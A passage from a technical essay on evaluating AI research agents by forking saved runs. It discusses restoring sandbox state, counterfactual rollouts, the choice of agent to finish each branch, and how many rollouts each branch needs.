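A short list also lets the agent choose by elimination. With two options, an agent that knows only that the larger model won't fit in memory will pick the labels with no reason to expect much from them. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured the benefit of elimination by pooling the options of several related questions into one long list, so that each question's options included plausible answers to the others. On a reading test, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for the strongest model and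 by 24 for the weakest. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the format. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also found that the ranking changed when models wrote their own answers to two sets of exam questions instead of picking from a list, with some models moving up and others dropping markedly.

These were exam questions with known answers. Trehan and Chopra leave the comparison between choosing and proposing research directions to future work, so it is still unknown how well one predicts the other.

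The kitchen test is closer to a research choice because it measures whether a model notices that the best plan is missing. Each question in this part offers three plans and a fourth option stating that a faster plan exists. The researchers used an exact search to find the best plan and made two versions, one that lists it and one that leaves it out. A model that always or never chooses the fourth option scores 50%.

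The 40 models designed for picking from lists scored between 45.9% and 56.3%. One of them, Tacit-2B, reported a faster plan in 98.4% of the questions that had one and in 97.9% of those that didn't. The best of ten general-purpose models, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 71.9%, compared with 82.8% when it only had to pick the best of four plans. Noticing a missing direction is probably harder in research, where the agent lacks the complete information these models had about the kitchen.

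### Remedies and their costs

Asking in both orders takes very little compute compared with the 112 GPU-hours of rollouts in the bug-report project. With more than two options, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) recommends showing each option equally often in each position. For five options, this takes five orders rather than all 120. The chance baseline depends on the scoring rule. If a model has to be right in all four rotations of a four-option question, independent guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts. Such a strict rule also gives no credit when options are nearly tied and the agent has no firm preference, so regret averaged over the orders is a fairer score in those cases.

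The evaluator can avoid handing the agent an idea by listing only directions that copies of the agent have proposed. But this leaves out the directions needed to expose confident mistakes. Different agents will also face different lists, which makes their scores hard to compare, and every new direction needs its own rollouts. Position can matter here too, since Kanke could not show that agents' top choices among their own proposed experiments were better than the ones they wrote first. As a compromise, the evaluator can keep proposals from experts and other agents on the list, record which directions the tested agent also proposed, and report its results separately for those directions and the rest.

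An "other" answer lets the agent reject the whole list. The evaluator should ask the agent to describe the direction it would take instead, and must then run that direction to score it. Removing the best option from some questions shows whether the agent chooses "other" when it should. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted correct answers from their pooled lists and allowed "none" as a reply, seven of eight open-weight models still answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions. Printing "none of these" as an option in ordinary multiple choice reduced such errors for all eleven models tested, but ten of them also rejected more answerable questions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 70% to 24%, and the rate of rejecting answerable ones rose from 5% to 16%.

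Allowing a "no preference" answer would separate near-ties from firm choices, but agents may use it too often. In *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. One way to discourage this is to score "no preference" as a coin toss. In the bug-report project, that answer would add 1.5 points of regret, half the difference between the branches. An agent with even a slight, well-founded preference would then do better on average by choosing a branch.

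The options-only baseline takes little compute, but using it as a filter also removes forks that a sound general principle would settle. The evaluator can instead keep those questions and report the agent's score with and without the prefix. If the two scores are close, the agent may be choosing well by general rules, but the probe gives little evidence of whether it can learn from the first six hours of the project.

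## Restoring a saved state and running each branch

Comparing branches is fair only if every branch starts from the state the agent was in when it chose. The evaluator has to restore the files, processes, context and remaining budget, and also account for GPU memory, random seeds, clocks and outside services.

### What a saved state has to contain

| Part of the state | What can go wrong in a branch without it |
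|---|---|
| Files | The agent's repairs to the data format are missing |
| Running processes | A loaded dataset or a background job disappears |
| GPU memory | A training job loses hours of progress |
| Context and hidden reasoning | The agent forgets a plan it had made |
| Random seeds | Repeats come out identical, or nobody can check the restore |
| Clocks | The agent believes its deadline has passed |
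| Outside services | One branch reads or changes another's data |
| Remaining budget | One branch gets more hours than another |

Files and processes have to be restored to the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a live process with data in memory that is no longer on disk, while restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have changed since the state was saved.

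GPU memory is harder to save. The most widely used open-source tool for freezing Linux processes, Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace (CRIU), doesn't save it by default. *CRIUgpu* (2025) adds plugins that save it through NVIDIA's and AMD's drivers. But according to *Foundry* (2026), NVIDIA's driver still can't save memory that several processes share, so it can't directly handle a language model running across several GPUs. Training jobs that share memory this way would have the same problem.

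The evaluator can often avoid the problem by saving between actions, when no job is running. *TenonAgent* (2026) gives conditions under which files alone are enough to rebuild an agent's *sandbox*, the isolated environment where its commands run:

- The agent's context and progress are stored outside the sandbox.
- Every action starts a fresh process and needs nothing left running by an earlier one.
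- Everything that later actions need is in designated folders.
- The last action and all the processes it started have ended.

The bug-report agent could meet these conditions at hour six, because its last training job has finished and it is reading through errors. A stop at a random time will often fall during training. The training program then has to save its progress to disk, including the model's weights, the optimiser's internal values and its position in the data.

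The agent's restored context can be incomplete even when the log looks complete. Many models reason before they act, and some providers hide the reasoning or return it only in encrypted form. Suppose the bug-report agent has decided, in hidden reasoning, to go back to the labels if the larger model shows no gain by hour ten. If the evaluator rebuilds the context from the visible log, it will lack that plan, and the larger-model branch may do worse than it would have with the plan intact.

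To check a restore, the evaluator keeps the random seeds the same so that the restored run can be compared with the original. For the rollouts, each repeat needs fresh seeds. This is easy to get wrong when processes are restored from memory, because the random-number generator's state is restored too, and five supposedly independent repeats may all draw the same numbers.

Timing can affect a branch even if the agent never checks the time. *Planarian* includes a test on video games, where taking a snapshot can change the timing of the frames. The researchers therefore added a control that took snapshots but never restored one. This control scored higher than an agent without snapshots, so saving the state may itself have changed the results. A research agent that tracks its deadline by the system clock will also misjudge how much time it has left if its branch starts a week later, unless the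 evaluator adjusts the clock or the deadline.

Outside services are the hardest part because the evaluator doesn't control them. Planarian records how to undo each change an agent makes to a remote database, which is enough to restore an earlier state but not to run two branches side by side. It therefore blocks a forked copy from any service that can't make a separate copy of its own data. Without the block, agents in two branches that log to the same experiment tracker could read each other's scores.

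*ACRFence* (2026) handles actions that can't be undone, such as payments. If a restored agent repeats a call from the original run, it receives the recorded reply. If it makes a different call, the system blocks it until someone declares a new branch. Recorded replies are useful for checking a restore, but they can hide variation between repeats. If the bug-report agent asks an outside language model which labels look wrong, five repeats that all receive the same recorded answer will look more alike than if the model had answered each one anew.

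Every branch in a test needs the full fourteen hours of remaining budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, instead reserves the fork's saved budget from the parent's budget. It also discards actions that were still pending when it saved the state. A test needs to do this too, because otherwise both branches of the bug-report project might begin by training the larger model.

### How long saving and restoring take

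Dong and colleagues measured several tools on coding agents that search for a repair by trying many paths and backtracking. These are the average times per operation:

| Method | Save (seconds) | Restore (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files and replay every command | 0.31 | 14.2 |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | 0.65 | 2.57 |
| CRIU with a copy of the files | 0.57 | 0.61 |
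| CubeSandbox | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| E2B | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 | 0.002 |

DeltaBox, the researchers' own system, is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and restores a process by copying one kept frozen in memory. It keeps all branches of a task in one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's kernel and any files outside the managed project folder. If one branch installs a package outside that folder, it could affect the other branches.

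Separate machines are safer for a research run, and their slower restore hardly matters. Dong and colleagues cite E2B's figure of about four seconds per gibibyte for a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. At that rate, 80 gibibytes would take a little over five minutes, which is short compared with a fourteen-hour branch. Restore time does matter if every command has to be replayed. Replay took 14 seconds for short coding runs, but in the bug-report project it would mean repeating six hours of training, probably with slightly different results.

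Frequent saving also adds little time. Planarian took a snapshot after every tool call, which added 1% to the completion time of system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of software build tasks. An evaluator can therefore save every step of a run and decide later where to fork it. These measurements don't cover GPU memory, so they apply only to snapshots taken between training jobs.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

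In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues give a formal condition for a good restore. Let σ be the operation that saves a state s, and ρ the operation that restores it. The environment is *forkable at horizon h* if

for every fixed sequence of h actions, running it from ρ(σ(s)) gives the same distribution of trajectories as running it from s.

If nothing in the environment is random, the two runs must end in identical states. Otherwise, each possible course of events must have the same probability in both runs. The horizon matters because a restored state can behave correctly for ten commands and fail at the eleventh, when a program tries to connect to a background server that is no longer running.

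The evaluator can't test every sequence of actions, but can start by rerunning a dozen recorded commands from the agent's original run in the restored copy and comparing the outputs. This will reveal most missing files and processes. If the next command was a training job, the evaluator can run it with the original seeds and check that the early training losses nearly match.

The evaluator can then let the agent follow the original direction to the end several times and compare the results with the original result. In the bug-report project, the original run scored 78%, and the four restored rollouts of the larger model scored 78%, 75%, 84% and 75%. These scores suggest that the restore worked, but they are only weak evidence. Even after a perfect restore, the original score would be the highest or lowest of the five about two times in five, so an original score outside the range of the other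 four wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

Li and colleagues checked their software tasks differently. They ran each task's known solution three times, with different seeds and the tests in a different order, and kept the task only if the tests gave the same results every time. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. The check removes the worst cases, but a test that fails at random one time in ten would still give three matching results 73% of the time. The check also doesn't cover states saved halfway through a run.

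To control outside services, they froze the versions of all software packages and replayed recorded replies to web requests. If a request matched no recording, they excluded the task. That rule would be too strict for a research agent with open web access, since a new direction will usually lead to new searches.

### How Counterfactual Rollout Replay works

Li and colleagues fork runs to train a software agent, not to test one. They start from a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts a task eight times, and each attempt scores 1 if its final code passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Every step in an attempt then gets the same credit, the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of the eight attempts pass, each step of a passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, including the steps that contributed nothing.

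Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR) gives separate credit to as many as four steps in each attempt. It chooses them with the formula

selection score = uncertainty × (1 + 0.6 × action type),

where uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities while it writes the action. The action type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. An edit with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.8 and beats a file read with an uncertainty of 0.7. Steps with an uncertainty of 0.4 or less are not eligible.

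At each chosen step, CRR restores the state and samples a different action from the same model. The model then continues from there until it submits its code or reaches the limit of 50 turns. The credit for the original action is

final score of the original run − final score of the alternative run.

This credit can be 1, 0 or −1. In one example, the agent had to fix a numerical error. At its third turn it opened the test file, found the relevant tolerance, and solved the task. In the alternative run it opened the documentation and failed, so opening the test file received a credit of 1. Li and colleagues caution that one such pair of runs can't establish that the action caused the success.

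The selector did find steps where the choice seemed to matter more. In a separate set of 300 runs, with four alternatives per step, 28% of the steps it selected were in the top tenth by difference in final score, compared with 10% for random selection and 24% for selection by uncertainty alone. This result is more encouraging for uncertainty than the studies of where advice helps an agent, although most of the selected steps were still outside the top tenth.

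### What the unbiasedness and variance results cover

Li and colleagues prove that for a step fixed in advance, the credit is right on average:

expected credit = Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, ã) over the alternative actions ã.

Here Q is the value of a branch when the model being trained finishes the run. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that restoring a saved state reproduces it exactly.

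Being right on average doesn't make a single comparison reliable, as the 4 misleading pairings out of 16 in the bug-report project show.

The proof also doesn't cover the way CRR chooses its steps. The selector ranks the steps of a finished run, so whether it picks the third step depends on how uncertain the model was at later steps. If uncertain steps are more common in failed runs, they will often outrank the third step there. The third step will then be selected mostly in successful runs, and its average credit will be too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selector changes the training objective. Stopping at random points avoids this problem in a test of judgment.

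The credit also differs from regret in that it compares an action with the average alternative instead of the best one. Suppose the bug-report agent has a third option worth 70%, such as collecting more low-quality data, and it chooses the larger model, worth 78%, over corrected labels, worth 81%. If the two alternatives are equally likely, their average is 75.5%, so the agent's choice has a credit of +2.5 points. Its regret, measured against corrected labels, is 3 points.

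A second result concerns noise. GRPO compares a run with the average of a group, which is fairly stable, while CRR compares it with a single alternative, which is noisier. But the two runs in CRR share everything up to the fork, so some of the variation between attempts cancels out. Let X be the original run's score, Y the alternative's and Ȳ the group average. CRR's credit has a lower variance only if

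Cov(X, Y) > ½ (Var Y − Var Ȳ) + Cov(X, Ȳ).

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two scores rise and fall together. Li and colleagues found that Cov(X, Y) was positive and rose from 0.044 to 0.128 during training, but they didn't show that the whole condition held.

This cancellation doesn't help when scoring a single fork. Once the saved state is fixed, luck in one branch is independent of luck in the other, so the two variances add. In the bug-report project, the difference between one rollout of each direction has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap the evaluator wants to measure.

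### Results on software tasks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 3,472 tasks and repeated the training with three seeds. These are the shares of test tasks that it solved:

| | GRPO | CRR |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Live | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| SWE-rebench | 27.9% | 32.6% |

CRR also used 321 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, compared with 188 for GRPO. The forks accounted for all of the extra 133 hours. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let GRPO train for as long as CRR on the same eight GPUs. GRPO then reached 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, still 5 points behind CRR.

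That advantage depends on forks using little compute. In a set of shorter experiments, every method got 48 H100-hours, and the researchers artificially increased the compute needed for saving, restoring and replaying. CRR solved 36.2% of tasks at the normal level, 34.8% at twice that level and 33.2% at four times, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. At four times the normal level, the budget covered only about 2,760 original runs instead of 6,000. Each figure comes from one training run, so these results place the break-even point only roughly, between two and four times the normal level.

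The researchers also tested how to spread the forks over a run, again with 48 H100-hours and one training run per row:

| Steps forked per run | Alternatives per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 36.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 35.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 36.6% |

With four forks per run, spreading them over more steps did at least as well as trying more alternatives at fewer steps. The differences are small compared with the variation of 0.6 to 0.8 points between seeds in the main experiment. Training can also tolerate noisy credit at each step because the errors average out over thousands of runs. But an evaluator scoring one particular answer needs repeats at that fork.

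None of this tests research judgment, because nobody asks the agent which direction is better, the alternatives are single actions, and the hidden tests give a quick, clear result. The condition for a good restore, the estimate of value from running alternatives, and the warning about cost also apply to research agents.

The average alternative run in CRR was short, at about 440 tokens or a little more, compared with roughly 3,200 for a full run. In one timing of 64 runs, creating the forks took 36 seconds and running them took 28. With a research agent, restoring a state might take minutes, but running each branch might take many hours.

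### What one fork costs in a long run

The computing cost of a test is

forks × directions × repeats × cost of the remaining run.

Suppose a project has 24 hours on one GPU and the evaluator forks it at hour 8. Sixteen hours remain, so two directions with five repeats each take 2 × 5 × 16 = 160 GPU-hours. If the evaluator instead forks runs at random times, 12 hours remain on average, and 50 forks with the same directions and repeats would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. Whether five repeats are enough depends on how much the results vary.

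The agent's own model usage is an additional cost. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for it in each of their six-day projects. If an agent spent that money evenly and the evaluator forked the run after two days, each rollout would cost about $2,000, and the ten rollouts for one fork would cost about $20,000.

Late forks take less compute. Forking the 24-hour run at hour 20, for example, would take only 40 GPU-hours. But a test made up mostly of late forks would leave out the early choices, which have the most time to affect the result.

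### Cheaper branches and their biases

The evaluator could stop each branch after four hours instead of sixteen, which would cut the fork's compute from 160 to 40 GPU-hours. However, this favours directions that produce gains early, so it can penalise an agent for planning ahead. In the bug-report project, the agent might spend three hours correcting labels before it trains anything. The larger model could then be ahead by 77% to 75% after four hours, even though corrected labels would win by 81% to 78% after sixteen.

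The evaluator also has to decide how much time to tell the continuing agent it has left. If the agent knows that only four hours remain, it may skip most of the labels and finish something quickly. An agent that expects fourteen hours may have no usable model when the run is cut off at four. The evaluator can check the short branches by running a random sample of forks to the end and counting how often the early leader wins. If it often loses, the short branches are a poor guide to how the full runs would end.

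Another option is to run a small pilot of every branch to the end, using a smaller model or less data. With a tenth of the data, the 160 GPU-hours might fall to about 16. But the better direction can depend on scale. A larger model may memorise 5,000 pairs of bug reports and do badly on new ones, but do well when trained on 50,000 pairs. The pilot would then make correcting the labels look better, even if it is the worse choice in the full project. Pilots are safer when every direction changes the same thing, such as a training setting whose effect is known to hold at both sizes.

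An evaluator might instead use pilot runs to decide which forks to run full branches from. This favours choices that matter at small scale, so the other forks also need a known chance of being selected.

**Reusing the original run.** The original run is one rollout of the direction the agent took, so it can replace one of the ten new rollouts and save 16 GPU-hours. CRR relies on this saving at every fork. As with mined forks, reusing the run is safe only if the evaluator chose the fork without looking at the result.

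Reusing the original run as a rollout can also make a faulty restore look like an advantage for the original direction. Suppose restoring the state loses a cache and lowers every score by 1 point. If all ten rollouts start from the restored state, both averages fall by 1 point and the comparison remains fair. If the original run is one of the five rollouts for the original direction, that direction's average falls by only 0.8 points, giving it an advantage of 0.2 points. With a single rollout per direction, as in CRR, the advantage would be the full point.

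Reusing the original run as a comparison for shorter branches requires some planning, because the evaluator has to score it at the same cut-off as the new branches. For example, if the branches start at hour 8 of a 24-hour run and stop after four hours, the evaluator can't make the comparison unless the agent saved a usable model at hour 12 of the original run.

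## Which agent should finish the branch

After the evaluator restores the saved state and starts each branch, an agent still has to do the remaining hours of work. In the bug-report project, giving that work to a stronger programmer reversed the result, making the larger model the better choice. In other cases, the reversal can be much larger.

Suppose a project needs a forecasting model that reaches a required accuracy. At the fork, the agent can rewrite the pipeline that prepares the data, or tune the model it already has. These are invented chances of reaching the target:

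| Direction | Strong agent finishes | Weak agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the data pipeline | 70% | 20% |
| Tune the existing model | 40% | 40% |

Whether to rewrite or tune depends on which agent will finish the branch. Rewriting is better by 30 percentage points with the strong agent, but tuning is better by 20 with the weak one. If the laboratory doesn't yet know which agent will take over, and the probability of getting the strong one is p, rewriting succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.5p and tuning with probability 0.4. Rewriting is therefore better only if p is above 0.4.

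Suppose the weak agent picks tuning because it expects to botch the rewrite. If the answer key comes from the strong agent's rollouts, the weak agent gets 30 points of regret even though it judged its own ability accurately. If it picks the rewrite, it gets full marks, although it would fail four times in five if it attempted the rewrite. The probe therefore has to specify who will carry out the chosen direction. Otherwise, an agent will probably assume that it will do the work itself.

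### Rollouts in backgammon

Backgammon programmers dealt with this dependence in the 1990s. In a talk, Galperin (1994) introduced "rollouts" as a way to improve a program's choices at decision points. A rollout in backgammon means playing a position to the end many times with different dice, while a fixed policy makes the moves for both sides. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper from the mid-1990s that went online in 2025, define

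V_P(x, a) = the expected result of taking action a in position x and then following policy P.

This is a branch value whose symbol includes the continuation policy, P. Their program estimates this value for the possible moves and plays the move with the highest value. P can be any player, and they tried several, from one that moves at random to TD-Gammon, a very strong neural network.

To grade the choices, they used about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had rolled out every legal move. A player's loss on a position is its regret, with TD-Gammon as the continuation policy. These are the average losses in points per game:

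| Player | Its own choices | Choices from its rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-2, about as good as a human beginner | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-1, a bad intermediate player | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-3, a stronger simple network | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |

Rollouts helped every player, including the random one. But the moves that looked best under random play still lost about twice as much as the moves Lin-2 chose without rollouts. A good move for someone who will play randomly afterwards is often not a good move for a strong player. Some of the remaining loss may instead come from the program dropping unpromising moves early to save time.

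### What the improvement guarantee covers

Rollouts have a mathematical guarantee behind them. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, states it in terms of cost, so lower is better:

J(rollout policy, x) ≤ J(base policy, x) for every state x at every stage,

where J is the expected cost from that state to the end. The base policy is the original player. The rollout policy picks, at each state, the action with the lowest expected cost if the base policy were to take over from the next step.

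If an agent takes the best direction at one fork and then carries on as usual, it will do at least as well on average as it usually does, because its usual choice was among those compared. Repeating the argument backwards from the last decision extends the result to the whole run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the agent does strictly better unless its usual policy was already optimal.

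The theorem's guarantee applies only when an agent follows its own branch values. If the weak agent at the pipeline fork does so, it tunes the model and succeeds 40% of the time. If it follows the strong agent's values instead, it attempts the rewrite and succeeds 20% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best direction in principle. Rollouts change the weak agent's choice at each step on the assumption that its later behaviour stays the same. The agent might have to learn to handle the later steps of a rewrite before new rollouts at the fork would favour rewriting.

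The theorem also assumes exact values. *AlphaRank* (2024) shows that with noisy estimates, improvement holds only with a certain probability. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) proves a version of the guarantee for any method that would continue the same way if restarted partway along its own path. A research agent that loses a hidden plan during the restore doesn't meet this condition, so its rollouts measure the value of a direction for a slightly different agent.

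### Four candidates

An evaluator can choose among four kinds of continuation policy. The last column gives the better direction at the pipeline fork when the weak agent takes the probe:

| Who finishes the branches | Question the rollouts answer | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| The tested agent, with its usual randomness | What was best for this agent? | Tune |
| The tested agent, made deterministic | What was best if it always took its most likely next step? | Depends on one path |
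| One fixed executor for all models | What was best if this executor did the work? | Depends on the executor |
| The strongest available agent or a human expert | What was best in principle? | Rewrite |

If the tested agent, unmodified, finishes the branch, the rollouts show what would actually have followed from the choice. This makes them the natural test for a laboratory deciding whether to let the agent run its own projects. The improvement guarantee also applies to these rollouts, at least approximately.

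The main fault is that every model gets its own answer key, so two models could give the same answer to the same probe and only one of them would be right. Very weak agents even get an advantage, because if an agent fails whatever direction it takes, all its branch values are zero and so is its regret at every fork. An evaluator therefore can't rank models by regret measured this way without also reporting how much their choices could have mattered. The computing time also grows with the number of agents. The bug-report fork takes 112 GPU-hours for one agent and would take 2,240 for twenty.

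The tested agent can finish the branch itself with its randomness removed, in which case one rollout per direction would seem to be enough. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design to train a model for tasks such as updating reminders and managing orders. The model first completes a task with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), and the system saves up to ten decision points. At each one, the system restores the state, samples two alternative decisions at a temperature of 1, and returns to greedy decoding until the task ends, so only the forked decision is random. A program then checks whether each branch met all the task's requirements.

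One task needs at most 21 completed paths, counting the original and two alternatives at each of ten forks. When one decision led to success and another to failure, the pair became a training example. Greedy continuations make these pairs less likely to reflect luck, because repeating a continuation should give the same result.

Training on 1,150 such pairs raised the model's score on all three benchmarks, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the model solved 50 of 89 tasks instead of 47. Yuan and colleagues don't report a version with random continuations, so these results don't show whether greedy decoding was better.

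A deterministic finisher follows a single path, which may not resemble the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a third agent's rewrite succeeds only if the agent later picks the right one of two software libraries. In ordinary runs it does so 45% of the time, so rewriting narrowly beats tuning, which succeeds 40% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the agent always picks the other library, so the rewrite always fails.

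Most of the saving also disappears in research runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero didn't make runs repeatable. Training adds its own randomness, and fixing the training seeds would repeat a single draw, which may not be typical.

**One executor for every model.** With a fixed executor, the evaluator runs each fork once and can reuse the answer key for any number of models. Kanke's *rTaste* gives proposed experiments to a separate executor for a similar reason. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* is the most detailed example, although it scores whole runs and has no forks. It gives every Researcher, human or model, the same Coder, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 that isn't told which kind of Researcher it is working for.

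The Coder's rules are meant to stop it from adding judgment. It must implement each description unchanged. If an important detail is missing, it must report a failure instead of filling the gap, and it may not run extra variants or suggest next steps. A second model screens the descriptions before the Coder sees them. In an average run, it rejected about 5.6 of the 49 experiments proposed by the best human expert on each task and 0.5 of the 24 proposed by Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing detail. A direction such as "correct the labels" would probably fail the same check, so an evaluator who wants a strict executor has to write longer options.

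*TasteVal* fixes only part of the continuation policy, because the Researcher still makes every later decision. This suits a test of judgment over a whole project, but in a test of one choice, the agent's bad decision at hour ten could undo the benefit of its good answer at hour six. The evaluator can avoid this by having the executor make the later decisions too, so that the tested agent affects the result only through its answer.

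The main fault of a fixed executor is that its weaknesses help determine which answer counts as correct. If it is bad at rewriting pipelines, tuning will be the right answer for every model. Jaffe and Sherburn state that their compute multipliers hold only relative to their Coder, among other conditions. They also tested whether splitting the work lowers a model's score. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). This is reassuring for Opus 4.8, but the Coder was also Opus 4.8. Splitting the work could have a larger effect on a Researcher whose own coding is much weaker or stronger than the Coder's.

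A fixed executor may also favour models that resemble it. Tesauro and Galperin advised some suspicion of their best player's score because that player used the same TD-Gammon network that had graded the test positions.

**The strongest agent or a human expert.** This option comes closest to measuring which direction was best in principle, because fewer good directions fail through poor execution. It worked well in backgammon, where grades from TD-Gammon's rollouts matched the results of full games. For example, a player that broke even with basic TD-Gammon over thousands of games had almost the same average loss on the test positions.

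Its main fault is the one in the pipeline example, where a weak agent loses marks for taking its own limits into account. The answer key may also go out of date quickly, because a stronger agent may succeed with directions where today's best agents fail. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

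A very strong finisher can also hide the difference between directions by succeeding with all of them. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) examines this problem in training language models to reason, where a "prover" policy completes a solution to show how good an earlier step was. It argues that a good prover's results must differ between the steps being compared, so strength alone isn't enough. As one starting point, it proposes letting the model itself make K attempts and keeping the best.

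Suppose the weak agent made several independent attempts at each direction from the pipeline fork. With one attempt, tuning leads by 20 points. With three, tuning succeeds 78% of the time and rewriting 49%, a gap of about 30 points. With twenty, both succeed nearly always and the gap is about 1 point. Extra attempts never change which direction is ahead, because the same agent makes all of them, so they can't replace an agent with different skills.

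Having human experts finish the branch is expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an expert's run at $9,123, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so ten expert rollouts would cost about $91,000. Each rollout also needs a new person, because an expert would remember the first branch when starting the second. Differences between people then add to the noise. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* would be enough for only two forks with ten rollouts each.

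For comparing models, a fixed executor is probably the best of the four options, provided the agent is given a description of it in the probe. The evaluator can check how much the choice of executor matters by having a second one of different strength finish a random sample of the forks. If the better direction rarely changes, the answer key doesn't merely reflect how one executor works.

### When the agent goes back to the other direction

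The measured gap between two directions shrinks if the finishing agent returns to the direction it was meant to leave. In the bug-report project, for example, the gap falls from 3 points to 1.8 if 40% of the label-correcting rollouts return almost immediately to the larger model.

Agents probably differ in how readily they turn back from a failing branch. In *TasteVal*, the best human experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with under 3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and under 1% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are only suggestive, because cancelling one experiment isn't the same as giving up a direction.

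Clinical trials have the same difficulty, because some patients stop taking the drug or switch to the other treatment. Statisticians can compare patients by the treatment assigned to them, which is called *intention-to-treat* analysis, or by the treatment they received. Patients often switch because they are doing badly, so comparing by treatment received, which seems more direct, means comparing groups that are no longer alike.

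The weak agent at the pipeline fork shows what can go wrong. Its 20% success rate assumed that it would stick with the rewrite. Suppose the evaluator assigns 100 rollouts to rewriting but lets the agent switch approaches. In 50 of them, the agent runs into trouble and goes back to tuning, which now succeeds only 30% of the time because the agent has lost hours. The other 50 continue with the rewrite, and 20 of those succeed. Another 100 rollouts use tuning throughout.

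| Comparison | Rewrite | Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Direction assigned, agent free to switch | 35% | 40% |
| Direction followed in the end | 40% | 37% |
| Agent held to its direction | 20% | 40% |

Sorting the rollouts by the direction they followed makes rewriting look better than tuning, but both of the other comparisons contradict that for this agent. Rollouts that abandoned a rewrite when it was going badly are now counted as tuning, so their failures lower tuning's success rate. Discarding rollouts that "didn't follow the direction" is a similar mistake, because the 50 remaining rewrites succeed 40% of the time and appear to tie with tuning.

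Trial statisticians sometimes correct for switching by dividing the difference in outcomes between the assigned groups by the difference in the share of each group that took the treatment. Here that gives −5 / 0.5 = −10 points, half the gap measured when the agent can't switch. The correction fails because the lost hours affect the result, and because the rollouts that switched were the ones most likely to fail.

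The other two rows are both correct, but for different questions. When the agent is free to switch, the rollouts measure the value of *starting* on the rewrite. This matches the definition of V_P, in which the policy behaves normally after the first action. It also gives credit for exploring. A risky idea can be a good first choice if an hour's work will show whether it is worth continuing, because a good researcher would drop it if it isn't.

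If the agent has to stick to its direction, the rollouts measure how good it is to follow the rewrite to the end. Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can enforce this, for instance by telling the agent to continue and having a monitor block work on the alternative. But an agent forced to continue after clear evidence of failure no longer behaves normally, which can make exploratory directions look worse than they are.

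Existing systems handle switching differently. Yuan and colleagues fork single-turn decisions of about 70 tokens, and the agent can still make the rejected tool call on its next turn. If it does and the task succeeds on both branches, the fork yields no training pair. In *TasteVal*, the Coder must follow the experiment's description, but the Researcher can cancel the experiment or change direction for the next one.

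In most tests of judgment, the evaluator should let the agent switch directions but still score each rollout under the direction it was assigned, because the score then reflects what choosing that direction would lead to in practice. The agent needs to spend enough time on the assigned direction for the test to be meaningful. One compromise is to hold it there until the first informative result, such as the accuracy after correcting 1,000 labels, and then let it decide freely. The probe should describe the same arrangement, since an agent might sensibly choose to try the rewrite for two hours but not commit to it for fourteen.

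## How many runs per branch are needed

Two rollouts of the same direction can end differently even when the same agent finishes both. An evaluator may therefore need dozens of rollouts to label the better direction at a single fork, but can measure how good an agent's choices are on average with as few as one rollout per branch if there are many forks.

### Ranking two directions at one fork

Suppose direction A succeeds 60% of the time and direction B 40%, and an evaluator who doesn't know these rates runs each once. Both runs succeed 24% of the time and both fail another 24%, so the result is a tie 48% of the time. A alone succeeds 36% of the time, and B alone 16%. If the evaluator labels the only direction that succeeded as the better one, the label is wrong 31% of the time (16/52).

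With n rollouts per branch, the difference between the two observed success rates averages 0.2, with a variance of

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n = 0.48 / n.

For moderately large n, this difference roughly follows a normal distribution. A normal variable is positive 95% of the time if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the evaluator needs

0.2 = 1.645 × √(0.48 / n), which gives n ≈ 32.5,

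or 33 rollouts per branch. The exact probabilities are:

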